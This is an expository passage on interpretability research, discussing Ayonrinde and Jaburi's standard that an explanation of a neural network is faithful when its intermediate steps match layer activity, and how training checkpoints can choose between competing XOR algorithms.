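Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that an explanation must match more than a network's outputs. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer. They argue that explanations judged by this standard can be more than just-so stories, because the network contains a particular computation for them to match.

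Their requirement rules out many explanations that merely give the right answers, but it may leave more than one. Both algorithms for "exclusive or" also passed tests on the network's internal activity. Requiring an explanation to match every number in every layer would exclude more candidates. It would also make the explanation more like a copy of the network, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are shorter than what they explain.

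Evidence from training can sometimes decide between explanations that fit the finished network equally well. Suppose two algorithms both fit a network that computes XOR, and one of them checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. If early checkpoints output 1 whenever at least one input was 1, and later ones learned the exception, that order would favour this algorithm as an account of how the network developed. If training provided no such evidence, a researcher should report both algorithms.
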